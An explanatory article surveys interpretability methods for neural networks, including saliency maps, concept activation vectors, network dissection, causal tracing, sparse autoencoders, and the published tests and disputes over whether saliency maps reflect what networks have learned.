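# What became of saliency maps, concept activation vectors, network dissection and causal tracing

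## What were the earlier methods, and what would count as one surviving?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure finds by making small corrections over many examples. Because no programmer writes the rules the network follows, anyone who wants to know why it labelled a photograph "zebra" has to investigate after the fact.

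Between 2013 and 2022, four methods became well known: saliency maps, concept activation vectors, labelling single neurons and, for language models, causal tracing. Most researchers who study large language models now use other tools. That alone does not mean the older methods failed, because researchers also drop a method when the field moves to a different kind of model, and sometimes they keep the method but rename it.

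### Layers, neurons and gradients

AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, takes in a photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function, usually one that turns negative results into zero (a ReLU). The results are the layer's activations, and each entry in that list is called a neuron, or unit. In AlexNet's first five layers, a unit is a whole channel, which applies the same small filter at every position in the image and so produces a coarse map of where some pattern appears. These layers have 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 units. The last layer outputs one number per class. The version trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, has a thousand classes.

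That final number is the class score, or logit. A function called softmax turns the scores $S_c$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

The difference between a class's score and its probability matters for explanations because the probability also depends on the other classes' scores. Suppose there are only two classes, with scores of 2 for zebra and 1 for horse. The probability of zebra is then 0.73. If the horse score drops to −1, the probability of zebra rises to 0.95, although the zebra score has not changed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used raw scores for this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

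A gradient is a list of slopes, each giving how fast an output would change if one number changed slightly. During training, software computes the slope of the network's error with respect to every weight and adjusts the weights accordingly. Interpretability researchers use the same method but hold the weights fixed and compute the slope of a class score with respect to the pixels or the activations of a middle layer. The result describes tiny changes around one input, so it can be a poor guide to what would happen if half the picture were missing.

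For text, take GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. It receives a passage cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a logit for every token that might come next. Given "The Space Needle is located in the city of", it should put "Seattle" on top. GPT-2 XL is a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. Each token has its own list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the stream at token $i$ after layer $l$ is

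$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $a$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m$ comes from an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small two-step network that works on each token separately. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, 2021).

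The word "neuron" fits the MLP better than the residual stream. Inside the MLP, the non-linear function acts on each coordinate separately, so single coordinates have a special status. The residual stream has no such function. Rotating it, and rotating the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So there is little point in asking what any single coordinate of the stream means, and researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of coordinates, and a single neuron is the special case in which only one coordinate has a non-zero weight.

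### Four methods, four questions

A saliency map scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to the output. Simonyan and colleagues computed theirs from the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels, so the map is brightest where a small change would shift the score most. For text, each token gets a score. Dividing an output among inputs or internal parts is called attribution. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) write in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field, that gradient-based saliency was the dominant kind of interpretability in computer vision around 2020. Researchers working on text sometimes borrowed it but relied more on other techniques.

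Each saliency map covers one picture and marks pixels rather than concepts. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, give the example of two saliency maps of cats, one with brighter ears than the other. We can't tell from these maps how important ears are to the class "cat". Their own method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), starts from a concept that the user chooses and defines by examples; some of their experiments used only 30 pictures from a search engine. A simple classifier finds the direction in a layer's activations that separates, say, striped things from random images. TCAV then measures the share of zebra photographs for which a small move in that direction raises the zebra score. As another reason to look beyond saliency, Kim and colleagues cite a 2018 test by Adebayo and others, in which networks with randomised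 weights produced saliency maps similar to those of trained networks.

Network dissection is a method for finding what a single neuron responds to. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared the activation map of every unit in a layer with human annotations of 1,197 visual concepts. They labelled each unit with the concept that overlapped best, provided the overlap passed a threshold. Earlier work had found a unit for table lamps and another for bicycle wheels, but a person had to look at pictures and guess what each unit detected. The new procedure automated that step. From 2017 on, language researchers similarly linked individual neurons to sentiment, syntax or particular strings of tokens.

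Causal tracing tries to find where a model stores a fact. Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on a sentence about the Space Needle that it completes with "Seattle", and recorded all its internal states. They ran it again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", which usually makes the model answer wrongly. In further runs they kept the noise but restored one recorded state at a time. If restoring a single state brings "Seattle" back, that state carries something the answer depends on. The researcher changes the model's internals while it runs and watches the output, without using gradients. This general approach is called activation patching.

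Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, sort research by its questions too. They put saliency methods under "why did my model make this particular decision?" and network dissection under the question of how a model solves a whole class of problems. The second group also includes work on circuits, which are small sets of a model's parts and connections that each account for one behaviour. On this view, labelling neurons was early work in a tradition that later turned away from it, which doesn't fit well with the idea that a new field simply replaced the old methods.

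### The trouble with single neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names, depending on the context. The label "city names" would be correct for this neuron but badly incomplete. The blog post *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* credits Nguyen and others with first identifying such neurons in deep networks, in 2016, though Sharkey and colleagues also cite a paper from 2015. How common they are depends on the model. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues report that many neurons in the early layers of one image model match a single feature, meaning one property of the input, such as a curve. They write that this seems to be rare in large language models.

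Their explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so one feature at full strength also registers as about 0.31 of each neighbour. A network can tolerate or filter out that interference as long as few features are active at once.

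Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, since a layer then has more features than neurons. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, though, because a layer might have more neurons than features and still spread its features across them. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) accordingly treats superposition as a possible cause of some polysemantic neurons. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about how far their toy-model results apply to real networks.

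If features are directions and only a few are active at a time, a search for those directions might recover them. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that performs the search. In the version of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, it takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, computes a longer list of coefficients $\mathbf{c} = \mathrm{ReLU}(M\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})$, and rebuilds the vector as $\hat{\mathbf{x}} = M^T\mathbf{c}$. Each row of $M$ is one direction in a learned dictionary. Training minimises

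$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \alpha\|\mathbf{c}\|_1$$

where the squared error penalises a bad reconstruction and the term with $\alpha$ pushes most coefficients to zero. For Pythia-70M, a small language model with 512 numbers per token in its residual stream, a dictionary of twice that size holds 1,024 directions.

To judge the result, Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe each direction from sample texts and then predict its activations on other texts. Each direction's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activations. On average the learned directions scored well above single coordinates and several other kinds of direction, but the advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last. Some scores were also low, and the first five directions in one layer ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. The method still became popular, and *Sparse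 Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies of it.

### A short timeline

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Simonyan and colleagues publish gradient saliency maps for image classifiers |
| 2016 | Language researchers begin publishing focused analyses of what networks encode; Nguyen and others describe polysemantic neurons |
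| 2017 | Bau and colleagues introduce network dissection; Kim and colleagues introduce TCAV |
| 2018 | Adebayo and others test saliency maps on networks with randomised weights |
| 2020 | A group at OpenAI starts a series of articles on circuits in image models |
| 2021 | Elhage and colleagues take the study of circuits to transformers |
| 2022 | Meng and colleagues introduce causal tracing; Elhage and colleagues demonstrate superposition in toy models |

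*Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* divides this history into waves. On its account, the first ran from about 2012 to 2021 and ended in a crisis over polysemantic neurons. The second began in 2022 with superposition and sparse autoencoders and, the post argues, had reached its own crisis by about 2025. The post describes itself as vague and subjective, and that applies to the dates too. Still, no settled successor replaced the older methods.

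### Four possible fates

A method is refuted for a particular purpose when it fails a test it could have passed of a specific claim about what it shows. The test by Adebayo and others can refute the claim that a saliency map shows what a network has learned, because a network with random weights has learned nothing. Simonyan and colleagues also used their maps to locate the object in a photograph. That use is judged by how well the predicted box fits the object, so a failure on the randomised networks would not settle whether the maps work for it.

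Other methods may have been absorbed under another name. A method counts as absorbed only if the newer method uses the same calculation, or nearly the same one. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) places concept activation vectors in the same line of work as methods that steer a language model by injecting concept directions into its hidden layers. Saphra and Wiegreffe go further, arguing that current research often reinvents the methods of earlier language researchers. Both had published in that earlier community, so their claim needs to be checked formula by formula.

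A method can also fall out of use in one field while remaining in use in others. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) cites studies in which saliency maps highlighted clinically meaningful regions in the diagnosis of brain disease, and others in which they exposed token-level bias. Continued use is stronger evidence that people want a method than that it works. According to the same paper, a saliency map can highlight tokens consistent with a wrong answer, which makes that answer look justified.

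Abandonment without a decisive test is the hardest fate to establish, because it means showing that people stopped using a method without any experiment giving them reason to. This can happen when researchers change subject. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that many researchers, including the circuits group, moved to language as systems such as GPT-3 appeared. Network dissection relies on images annotated pixel by pixel, so researchers could not apply it to text unchanged.

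These fates apply to particular uses of a method, so one method can meet several of them. Meng and colleagues claimed that causal tracing finds the states on which a factual answer depends, and that those states indicate which weights to change to edit the fact. Evidence could refute the second claim without refuting the first. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly distinguish the usefulness of sparse autoencoders from their faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. They judge that a direction can remain useful for controlling a model even if the account of how the model uses it turns out to be wrong.

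## How does a saliency map decide which parts of an input mattered?

Researchers have proposed many formulas for the scores in a saliency map, and these can give very different results for the same input to the same network, even when nobody has made a mistake. A network with two inputs is enough to show why:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

The output is 0 when both inputs are 0. It rises with them until their sum reaches 1, then stays there, which is called saturation. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ could stand for two patches of stripes in a zebra photograph, either of which is enough for the full zebra score. At the input (1, 1) the output is 1, and the problem is to work out how much each patch mattered. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used a network of this kind to argue against several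 earlier methods.

### From the plain gradient to Grad-CAM

Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In such a model the size of a weight shows how important its pixel is. A deep network isn't linear, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient of the class score:

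$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}, \qquad M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$$

Each pixel has three slopes, one per colour $k$, and the map $M$ keeps the largest absolute value. The map therefore doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the zebra score.

In the two-input network, the gradient at (1, 1) is 0 for both inputs because the output has already flattened. This correctly shows that a slight change to the inputs wouldn't affect the output, but it doesn't explain why the output is 1 rather than 0.

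A weight on its own also ignores how much of the input is present. In a linear model, pixel $i$ adds $w_i x_i$ to the output, so the natural next step was to multiply the gradient by the input:

$$a_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this product as an estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The estimate treats the function as a straight line. For the two-input network, it is 1 × 0 = 0, so the multiplication doesn't help.

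One could also remove part of the input and observe the effect directly instead of estimating it. Zeiler and Fergus did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) by covering parts of a photograph and watching the classifier's output. In the two-input network, removing $x_1$ leaves the output at $f(0, 1) = 1$, and removing only $x_2$ also leaves it at 1. A researcher who tests one input at a time would conclude that neither mattered, even though removing both takes the output to 0.

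Guided backpropagation was an attempt to get clearer pictures. Zeiler and Fergus had also projected activations back to the image with a "deconvolutional network", but this worked badly in networks without max-pooling, a step that keeps only the largest of several neighbouring activations. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined that method with the ordinary gradient. Both pass a signal $R$ backwards through the layers and differ in what they do at each ReLU. The combined rule is

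$$R_i^{(l)} = \mathbf{1}[z_i > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R_i^{(l+1)} > 0] \cdot R_i^{(l+1)}$$

where $z_i$ is the number that entered the ReLU and each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The ordinary gradient uses only the first condition, and the deconvolutional network only the second. Discarding negative signals gives sharper images, but the result is no longer the gradient of anything, and evidence against a class may not show up. These were among the maps that hardly changed when Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, randomised the network's weights.

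Guided backpropagation also produces nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" when both animals are in the photograph. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, wanted maps specific to one class. An earlier method, class activation mapping, could do this only for networks with a particular final stage, so users often had to alter and retrain their network. Grad-CAM works on any convolutional network as it stands. It takes the channels $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, averages the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the $Z$ positions in each channel, and uses the averages as weights:

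$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

This is close to gradient times input, applied to a late layer instead of the pixels. The map is coarse (14 by 14 cells in the networks they used), so they multiplied it by the guided backpropagation map to recover detail. Asked which of two object categories a map showed, 43 online workers were right 61% of the time with the combined map and 44% with guided backpropagation alone.

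Selvaraju and colleagues also altered a photograph of a cat and a dog, too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. The Grad-CAM maps for cat and dog still highlighted the animals, and the researchers present this as robustness. But a map computed from the cat score can only show where the evidence for a cat lies, not why the network classified the photograph as an airliner.

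### Dividing up the whole output

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, set out to split a prediction into contributions from single pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and passes it back one layer at a time. Each neuron receives a share of the next neuron's score, in proportion to what it contributed to that neuron. In the most common version, the share is

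$$R_i^{(l)} = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j} + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j})} \, R_j^{(l+1)}$$

with $a_i$ the neuron's activation, $w_{ij}$ the weight of the connection and $\epsilon$ a small number that prevents division by zero. If two neurons contributed 3 and 1 to a third, they get three quarters and one quarter of its score. The aim is for the total to stay the same in every layer, so that the pixel scores add up to the class score.

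In ReLU networks, this rule gives nearly the same result as gradient times input, although it looks quite unlike a gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues proved in 2016 that the two become equal as $\epsilon$ goes to zero, provided that the denominator includes each neuron's bias (the constant it adds to its weighted sum). Across successive layers, each intermediate activation appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels and leaves the input times the product of the weights. LRP therefore also gives 0 to both inputs of the two-input network, and the constant 1 in the formula receives the whole score. The proof doesn't cover every form of LRP. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, for example, applies this rule to the final layer and a different one to the convolutional layers.

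DeepLIFT, developed by Shrikumar and colleagues, compares every activation with its value on a reference input and passes the differences back through the network. With (0, 0) as the reference, the ReLU's input falls by 2, from 1 to −1, while its output falls by only 1. DeepLIFT scales the contributions accordingly and assigns 0.5 to each input.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, reached the same division with ordinary gradients. Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and averages the slopes it meets on the way:

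$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs equal $\alpha$. The slope for each is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches one half and 0 after that, so the average slope is 0.5. Each input changes by 1, so each gets 0.5, and together they account for the output's whole rise from 0 to 1. In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral.

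### LIME and SHAP

All the gradient formulas require access to the network's internals. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs only the outputs, so it also works on models that have no gradient, such as a collection of decision trees. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed learning a simple model that imitates the complicated one around a single prediction. For a text, LIME deletes random sets of words, records the classifier's output for each altered text $z$, and fits a linear model $g$:

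$$\min_g \; \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for texts closer to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises a model that uses many words. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation.

The two-input network has only four combinations of present and absent inputs. If each missing input halves a combination's weight, and we ignore the penalty, the best linear fit gives each input a coefficient of 1/3. If all four combinations count equally, each coefficient is 1/2, and as the distant combinations count for less, the coefficients shrink towards 0. The result therefore depends partly on how the user defines "close". *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) also warns that LIME's explanations carry uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook.

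SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) removes that freedom. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took its formula from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payout among players who earned it together. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are present. The score of input $i$ is what it adds when it joins, averaged over every order in which the $n$ inputs could join:

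$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \, \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

If $x_1$ joins first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and $x_2$ adds nothing. If $x_2$ joins first, it gets the credit instead. Averaging over the two orders gives each input a score of 0.5. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, far too many to try every order, so users rely on approximations. The general-purpose one, Kernel SHAP, is LIME with weights chosen to produce Shapley values. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), Kernel SHAP assumes that the inputs are independent, so it can test combinations that never occur in real data.

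| What the score measures | Method | Score of each input at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a slight change | Plain gradient | 0 |
| Effect of removing one input | Occlusion | 0 |
| Straight-line estimate of removal | Gradient times input, LRP ($\epsilon$ near 0) | 0 |
| Coefficient in a local linear imitation | LIME | Between 0 and 0.5, depending on the weights |
| Share of the total change from (0, 0) | DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, SHAP | 0.5 |

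All of these scores are calculated correctly, and the right one to use depends on what a person wants to know. The score should be 0 if they want to know whether one patch of stripes was necessary, and 0.5 if they want to divide up the credit for the answer.

### What the axioms settle

There is no known correct saliency map to check a method's output against. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could not find an experiment that distinguished flaws in the attribution method from flaws in the network, or from the side effects of feeding the network unnatural images. They therefore listed properties that any good method should have and looked for a method that had them.

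Completeness means that the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, where $x$ is the input and $x'$ is the baseline. Sensitivity has two requirements. First, if the input and baseline differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score. Second, a feature the function ignores must get zero. The plain gradient fails the first requirement. For $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, going from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is 0. Completeness guarantees the first requirement because when only one feature differs, that feature must receive the whole change in output.

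SHAP's counterpart to completeness is local accuracy, which requires a base value plus all the scores to equal the prediction. Lundberg and Lee add missingness (an absent input scores zero) and consistency (if a model changes so that an input contributes more, its score doesn't fall). They prove that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum, only Shapley values have all three properties. Sundararajan and colleagues also prove a uniqueness result for integrated gradients, among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input. The two proofs are compatible because they cover different classes of method, but the methods they single out sometimes give different scores. Take the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the straight line from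 the baseline. Shapley values give each input one half, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have changed from their baseline values to their actual ones. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective".

Their other main axiom, implementation invariance, says that two networks with identical outputs on every input must get identical scores. They fault DeepLIFT and LRP for breaking it, but the version of LRP that equals gradient times input satisfies it, since gradients don't depend on how a network implements a function. The axiom suits a user who cares only about inputs and outputs, but not a researcher who wants to know how a network computes its answer, because it prevents the scores from reflecting differences in computation. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cautions that a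 method can satisfy the axioms and still fail to give a useful explanation.

### The choice of baseline

How the total change is divided between the inputs depends on the baseline. If the baseline for the two-input network is (0.5, 0) instead of (0, 0), the output starts at 0.5, and integrated gradients gives 1/6 to $x_1$ and 1/3 to $x_2$. If the baseline is (0, 1), both scores are 0, because the second patch of stripes is already present and the output doesn't change.

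For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline because it contains no objects and its class score is near zero. But the formula multiplies by $x_i - x_i'$, so any black pixel in the input scores exactly zero, even if the network relies on it, as it might on a zebra's black stripes. An image of random noise avoids this problem. They accept it as equally empty, though they found that black may give cleaner pictures of edges. For text, they replace each word's list of numbers with zeros, which correspond to no real word. Shrikumar and colleagues, working with DNA, used the average frequencies of the four bases or shuffled copies of the same sequence. They advise users to choose a baseline by deciding what they want to compare the input against.

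Gradient times input implicitly uses a baseline of zero. SHAP usually uses the model's average prediction as its baseline, as *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) explains, so its scores depend on which data the user averages over. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) apply these formulas to connections inside language models and still call the choice of baseline an active research topic.

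### Debugging, trust and spurious cues

Saliency maps were supposed to help developers debug their models, and sometimes they did. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts the activity of molecules and noticed that atoms with different neighbours got identical scores. They traced this to the architecture, which didn't properly combine information about atoms and pairs of atoms. They could confirm the flaw by inspecting the design, so the finding doesn't rest on the map alone.

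Saliency maps were also supposed to help people decide whether to trust a network. For a network that grades diabetic eye disease, Sundararajan and colleagues suggested that specialists could use the highlighted lesions to build trust in its predictions and decide borderline cases. They gave an example but did not test the idea with doctors. Selvaraju and colleagues had 54 online workers compare maps from a stronger and a weaker network that had both given the correct answer. On a scale from −2 to 2, the workers rated the stronger network more reliable by 1.27 with maps that combined Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, and by 1.00 with guided backpropagation alone. The workers could evidently tell the networks apart, but they could mostly do so with the older guided backpropagation maps.

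The third promise was that users would catch a model relying on a spurious cue, a feature that occurs with the right answer in the training data but is otherwise unrelated to it. In an example from *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023), a classifier separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 92.4% accuracy. LIME showed that this accuracy depended on a quirk of the dataset that would not help with real documents. Integrated gradients showed that a question classifier used the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

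Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to find and fix a gender bias in a network they had trained to tell doctors from nurses, using pictures from a search engine. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added pictures of female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures per class the same, accuracy on test images rose from 82% to 90%. Counting the men and women in the training pictures would have exposed the same imbalance, but someone would have had to suspect it first.

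## What did the tests of saliency maps show, and do the verdicts hold?

The gender-bias example shows that a saliency map can help someone find a real fault, but not how often maps mislead people, because researchers rarely publish the maps that didn't help. From 2018 on, several groups designed tests that a map could fail. Been Kim, who led the work on TCAV, co-wrote most of the critical papers discussed here, and some of the sharpest replies came from developers of LRP, so both sides included developers of competing methods.

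### Scrambling the weights and the labels

A saliency map that shows what a network has learned should look different for a network that has learned nothing. To illustrate how a map could fail this test, Adebayo and colleagues used an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture. Its output looks much like some saliency maps, although it uses no network or training data.

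They tested the maps in two ways. In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and computed the maps again. In the cascading version of this test, they started at the output layer and worked down, randomising one more block each time until no learned weights were left. In the layer-by-layer version, they randomised a single layer and left the others as trained. The networks included Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they randomised in 17 stages, and small networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

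In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it fitted more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network had memorised its training set and could only guess on new images. If its map for a handwritten zero matches the map from a network trained on the correct labels, the map can't be showing how the network recognises a zero.

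They compared maps using rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels by importance. They computed it once with the signs of the scores and once with absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, and a measure based on the direction of edges. To check these measures, they compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet pictures with random noise. All the values were very close to zero, so a high value indicates a resemblance.

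The plain gradient passed both tests. Adebayo and colleagues judged that Grad-CAM passed too, because its maps changed with the weights and became more disconnected after training on shuffled labels. But that verdict depends on the measure, since Grad-CAM's SSIM scores on Inception v3 were at the top of the range, along with those of the two methods that failed.

Those two were guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed at any stage of the weight test, even when the whole network was random. In one example, which used an X-ray from a contest to estimate children's bone age, the guided backpropagation maps from a trained and a fully random network were virtually indistinguishable. Shuffled labels did change the guided backpropagation maps, but most of the digit still received positive scores.

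Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. A viewer could still make out the bird from the test photograph in their maps after several blocks were randomized, and the rank correlation of absolute values reflected that resemblance. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

Both methods multiply by the input, which explains the difference. Suppose four pixels have values (0, 0, 1, 1), where the ones belong to a digit and the zeros to the background. With slopes of (3, −2, 1, −1), gradient times input gives (0, 0, 1, −1). With random slopes of (−1, 4, −2, 1), it gives (0, 0, −2, 1). The signs flip, but both maps are still zero on the background and nonzero on the digit, so a picture drawn from absolute values mostly shows the input.

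Plain gradient maps can show outlines too. Adebayo and colleagues worked this out for a network with one convolutional layer, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. The pattern of active ReLUs is the same throughout a uniform patch of sky, so the gradient is too. Both change at the edge of a wing, even if the filter is random.

### Objections to the randomisation test

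Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of task had influenced the result. An MNIST picture contains one digit and nothing else. A good map from a trained network highlights the digit, and a random network may respond to it as well, simply because there is nothing else to respond to. The maps would then match even if the method were sensitive to the weights. In their causal terms, the task is a confounder, since it determines both how the network was trained and which pictures the researcher tests. They therefore proposed measuring the effect across several tasks $t$ to which a picture $x$ could belong:

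$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S$ is the saliency map, $M_t$ a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ a random network.

They then built tasks in which the trained and the random network should rely on different parts of the image. In one, they put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from the first of two groups. The network reached about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted only the espresso. With a random network, or with the same network before this training, they highlighted both pictures.

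This refutes the general claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) likewise concludes that failing a weight test doesn't prove a method is insensitive to weights in general. But Yona and Greenfeld relied largely on example maps, and they built their tasks to bring out a difference. The original warning holds for someone debugging a classifier of ordinary photographs with one centred object in each, because that is the situation in which guided backpropagation failed.

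A separate objection concerns the similarity measures. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined SSIM, which for two patches $A$ and $B$ multiplies two factors. The first compares the patches' average scores, and the second is

$$\frac{c + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B)}{c + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)}$$

where cov is the covariance of the two patches, var the variance of each, and $c$ a constant. If either map is noise, the covariance is about zero and this second factor is small. A "method" that ignored the network and printed fresh noise every time would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks do look a lot like noise, so the plain gradient may have passed partly for the wrong reason.

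Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, estimated how much this matters. They averaged each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the input, which removes much of the noise, and repeated the test. The gradient methods did worse, as Binder and colleagues would predict, while guided backpropagation barely changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

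The order of randomisation can also bias the test. When a researcher scrambles only the top layers, the lower ones still respond to the bird and not the sky, so even a perfectly faithful map should keep some of its shape. Binder and colleagues proved that strong activations tend to keep dominating after the layers above them are randomised. Suppose a randomised neuron receives equal numbers of strong and weak inputs, the strong ones are ten times larger, and together the strong ones raise the neuron's activation. By their formula, the weak inputs then have only about a 3% chance of contributing as much as the strong ones.

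Networks with skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer, change even less. When one layer of a ResNet-34 was randomised, the class scores before and after were clearly correlated, so a faithful map shouldn't have changed much either. These arguments apply only to partly randomised networks, so they aren't a defence of guided backpropagation, which produced the same map even from a network with no learned weights.

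Binder and colleagues also found that another test reversed the ranking. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each picture with blurred copies and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP found patches that mattered more to the output than those chosen by the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. This may be because guided backpropagation highlights edges, which blurring destroys. A method could then do well on this test even if its maps reflected little about the network. Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test can show whether scrambling affects a map, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass.

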